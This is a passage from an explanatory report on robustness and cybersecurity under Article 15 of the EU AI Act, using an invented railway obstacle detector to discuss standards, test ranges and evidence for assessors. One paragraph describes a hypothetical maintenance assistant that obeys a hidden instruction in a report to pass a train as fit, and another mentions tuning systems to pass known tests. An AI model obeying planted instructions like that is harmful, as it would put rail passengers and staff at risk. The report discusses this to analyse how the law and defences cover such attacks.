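Until the standards arrive, suppliers can turn to guidance such as the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency. It offers practical recommendations in line with the Act, but it is not legally binding, and following it gives a supplier no legal presumption of conformity. The guideline singles out the joint draft, prEN 18229-2, as a technical reference, so that part is now out of date.

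### General rules or rules for each use

Tamponi and colleagues criticise the planned standards for trying to cover all AI systems in general terms. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission recognised that suppliers need at least a range of technical options to assess against a system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the planned standards are not yet that detailed, which leaves suppliers to choose their own tests.

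The invented detector failed its brightness requirement only in pictures 40% darker than the originals, so it would have passed if the supplier had tested only down to 20% darker. Article 15 does not specify which range to test. An assessor could object to the narrower one, but would have no agreed figure to cite.

Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards, with general standards setting common principles and more specific ones covering the context. For example, a general standard could require every supplier to state what must stay stable, under which changes, and how much variation is acceptable. A railway standard could then set the brightness range, the distances and the largest acceptable loss of recall.

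There is also a good case for general rules. The European Parliament and Council defend them as a way to protect people consistently across products. General rules cover new uses that have no specialist committee yet. A general duty to look for relevant attacks may stay useful longer than a fixed list of tests, because developers can tune a system to pass a known test. Specific standards would require more committees, and the existing committees have already missed two deadlines.

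The two approaches are compatible, and the amendment moves partway towards the layered one by requiring the Commission to request standards that help suppliers comply with the AI Act and product law together. The list from Portail Qualité also includes a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. This draft fits the detector more closely than a standard for all AI would, though it is specific to a task and not to railways. The layered approach is stronger for a detector because only people who know railways can say how dark a picture of the track may get.

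Another problem is that the list of attacks in paragraph 5 fits AI agents poorly. Suppose the hypothetical maintenance assistant reads a report with a hidden instruction to pass a train as fit, and obeys it. Nobody has poisoned its data or stolen anything. The report could be called an input designed to cause a mistake, but developers train such models to follow instructions in text, and the model did so. The mistake is in letting untrusted text control the system's actions. Limiting what the model is allowed to do may therefore help more than making it harder to fool.

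The list is weak here, but the law can still cover other attacks, because paragraph 5 introduces the list with the word "include" and its general duty covers any attempt to alter a system's outputs. The draft standard defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a short clause on threats to generative models. Paragraph 5 does not cover an agent that causes damage without an attacker. That case would have to come under the duty in paragraph 4 to withstand errors.

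Another complaint is about how the standards are made. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in their development. If standards define what "appropriate" means, their writers decide questions of acceptable risk that the law left open.

### What the detector's supplier could prove

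In December 2026, the supplier of the invented detector could not rely on a harmonised standard for robustness or cybersecurity. The supplier could still present evidence on each point in Article 15 to an assessor who used the article as a guide. All the evidence in the table is invented.

| Requirement | Evidence the supplier could offer | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | 30,000 staged encounters without a miss, which support a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Whether that rate is appropriate |
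| Consistent performance | A picture-by-picture comparison after every update | Whether recall has drifted since the last test |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Recall at each brightness setting, and results of fault injection | Whether these were the right changes and faults to test |
| Redundancy | Tests of the camera and radar together in fog | Other conditions in which both fail |
| No harmful feedback loops | Proof that the weights stay fixed in service | Loops through pictures saved for the next version |
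| Resilience to attack | Signed weights, records of the training data, and attacks adapted to the defences | Whether an untried board could hide a walker |

Some of this evidence is strong. A valid digital signature shows that the weights are the ones the engineers released, as long as the signing key is secure. If the network is small enough for the tools, formal verification can show that no brightness change within a stated range alters the detector's output for a given picture. The supplier can also prove that the detector met a written requirement.

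Test results cannot prove that the requirement was right. If an assessor thinks one miss in 10,000 is too many, or the brightness range is too narrow, the assessor and supplier disagree about acceptable risk, and more testing will not settle that. The supplier's best course is to agree the requirement with the assessor before testing, so that the supplier cannot choose the range after seeing the results.

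The amendment may help with one of the remaining gaps, the difference between staged and real encounters. It allows member states to permit real-world tests that check high-risk AI in Section B products, including trains, against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A state must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. The supplier could then run the detector on an ordinary line while a human driver kept control of the brakes, and compare the obstacles on that line with those in the staged tests.
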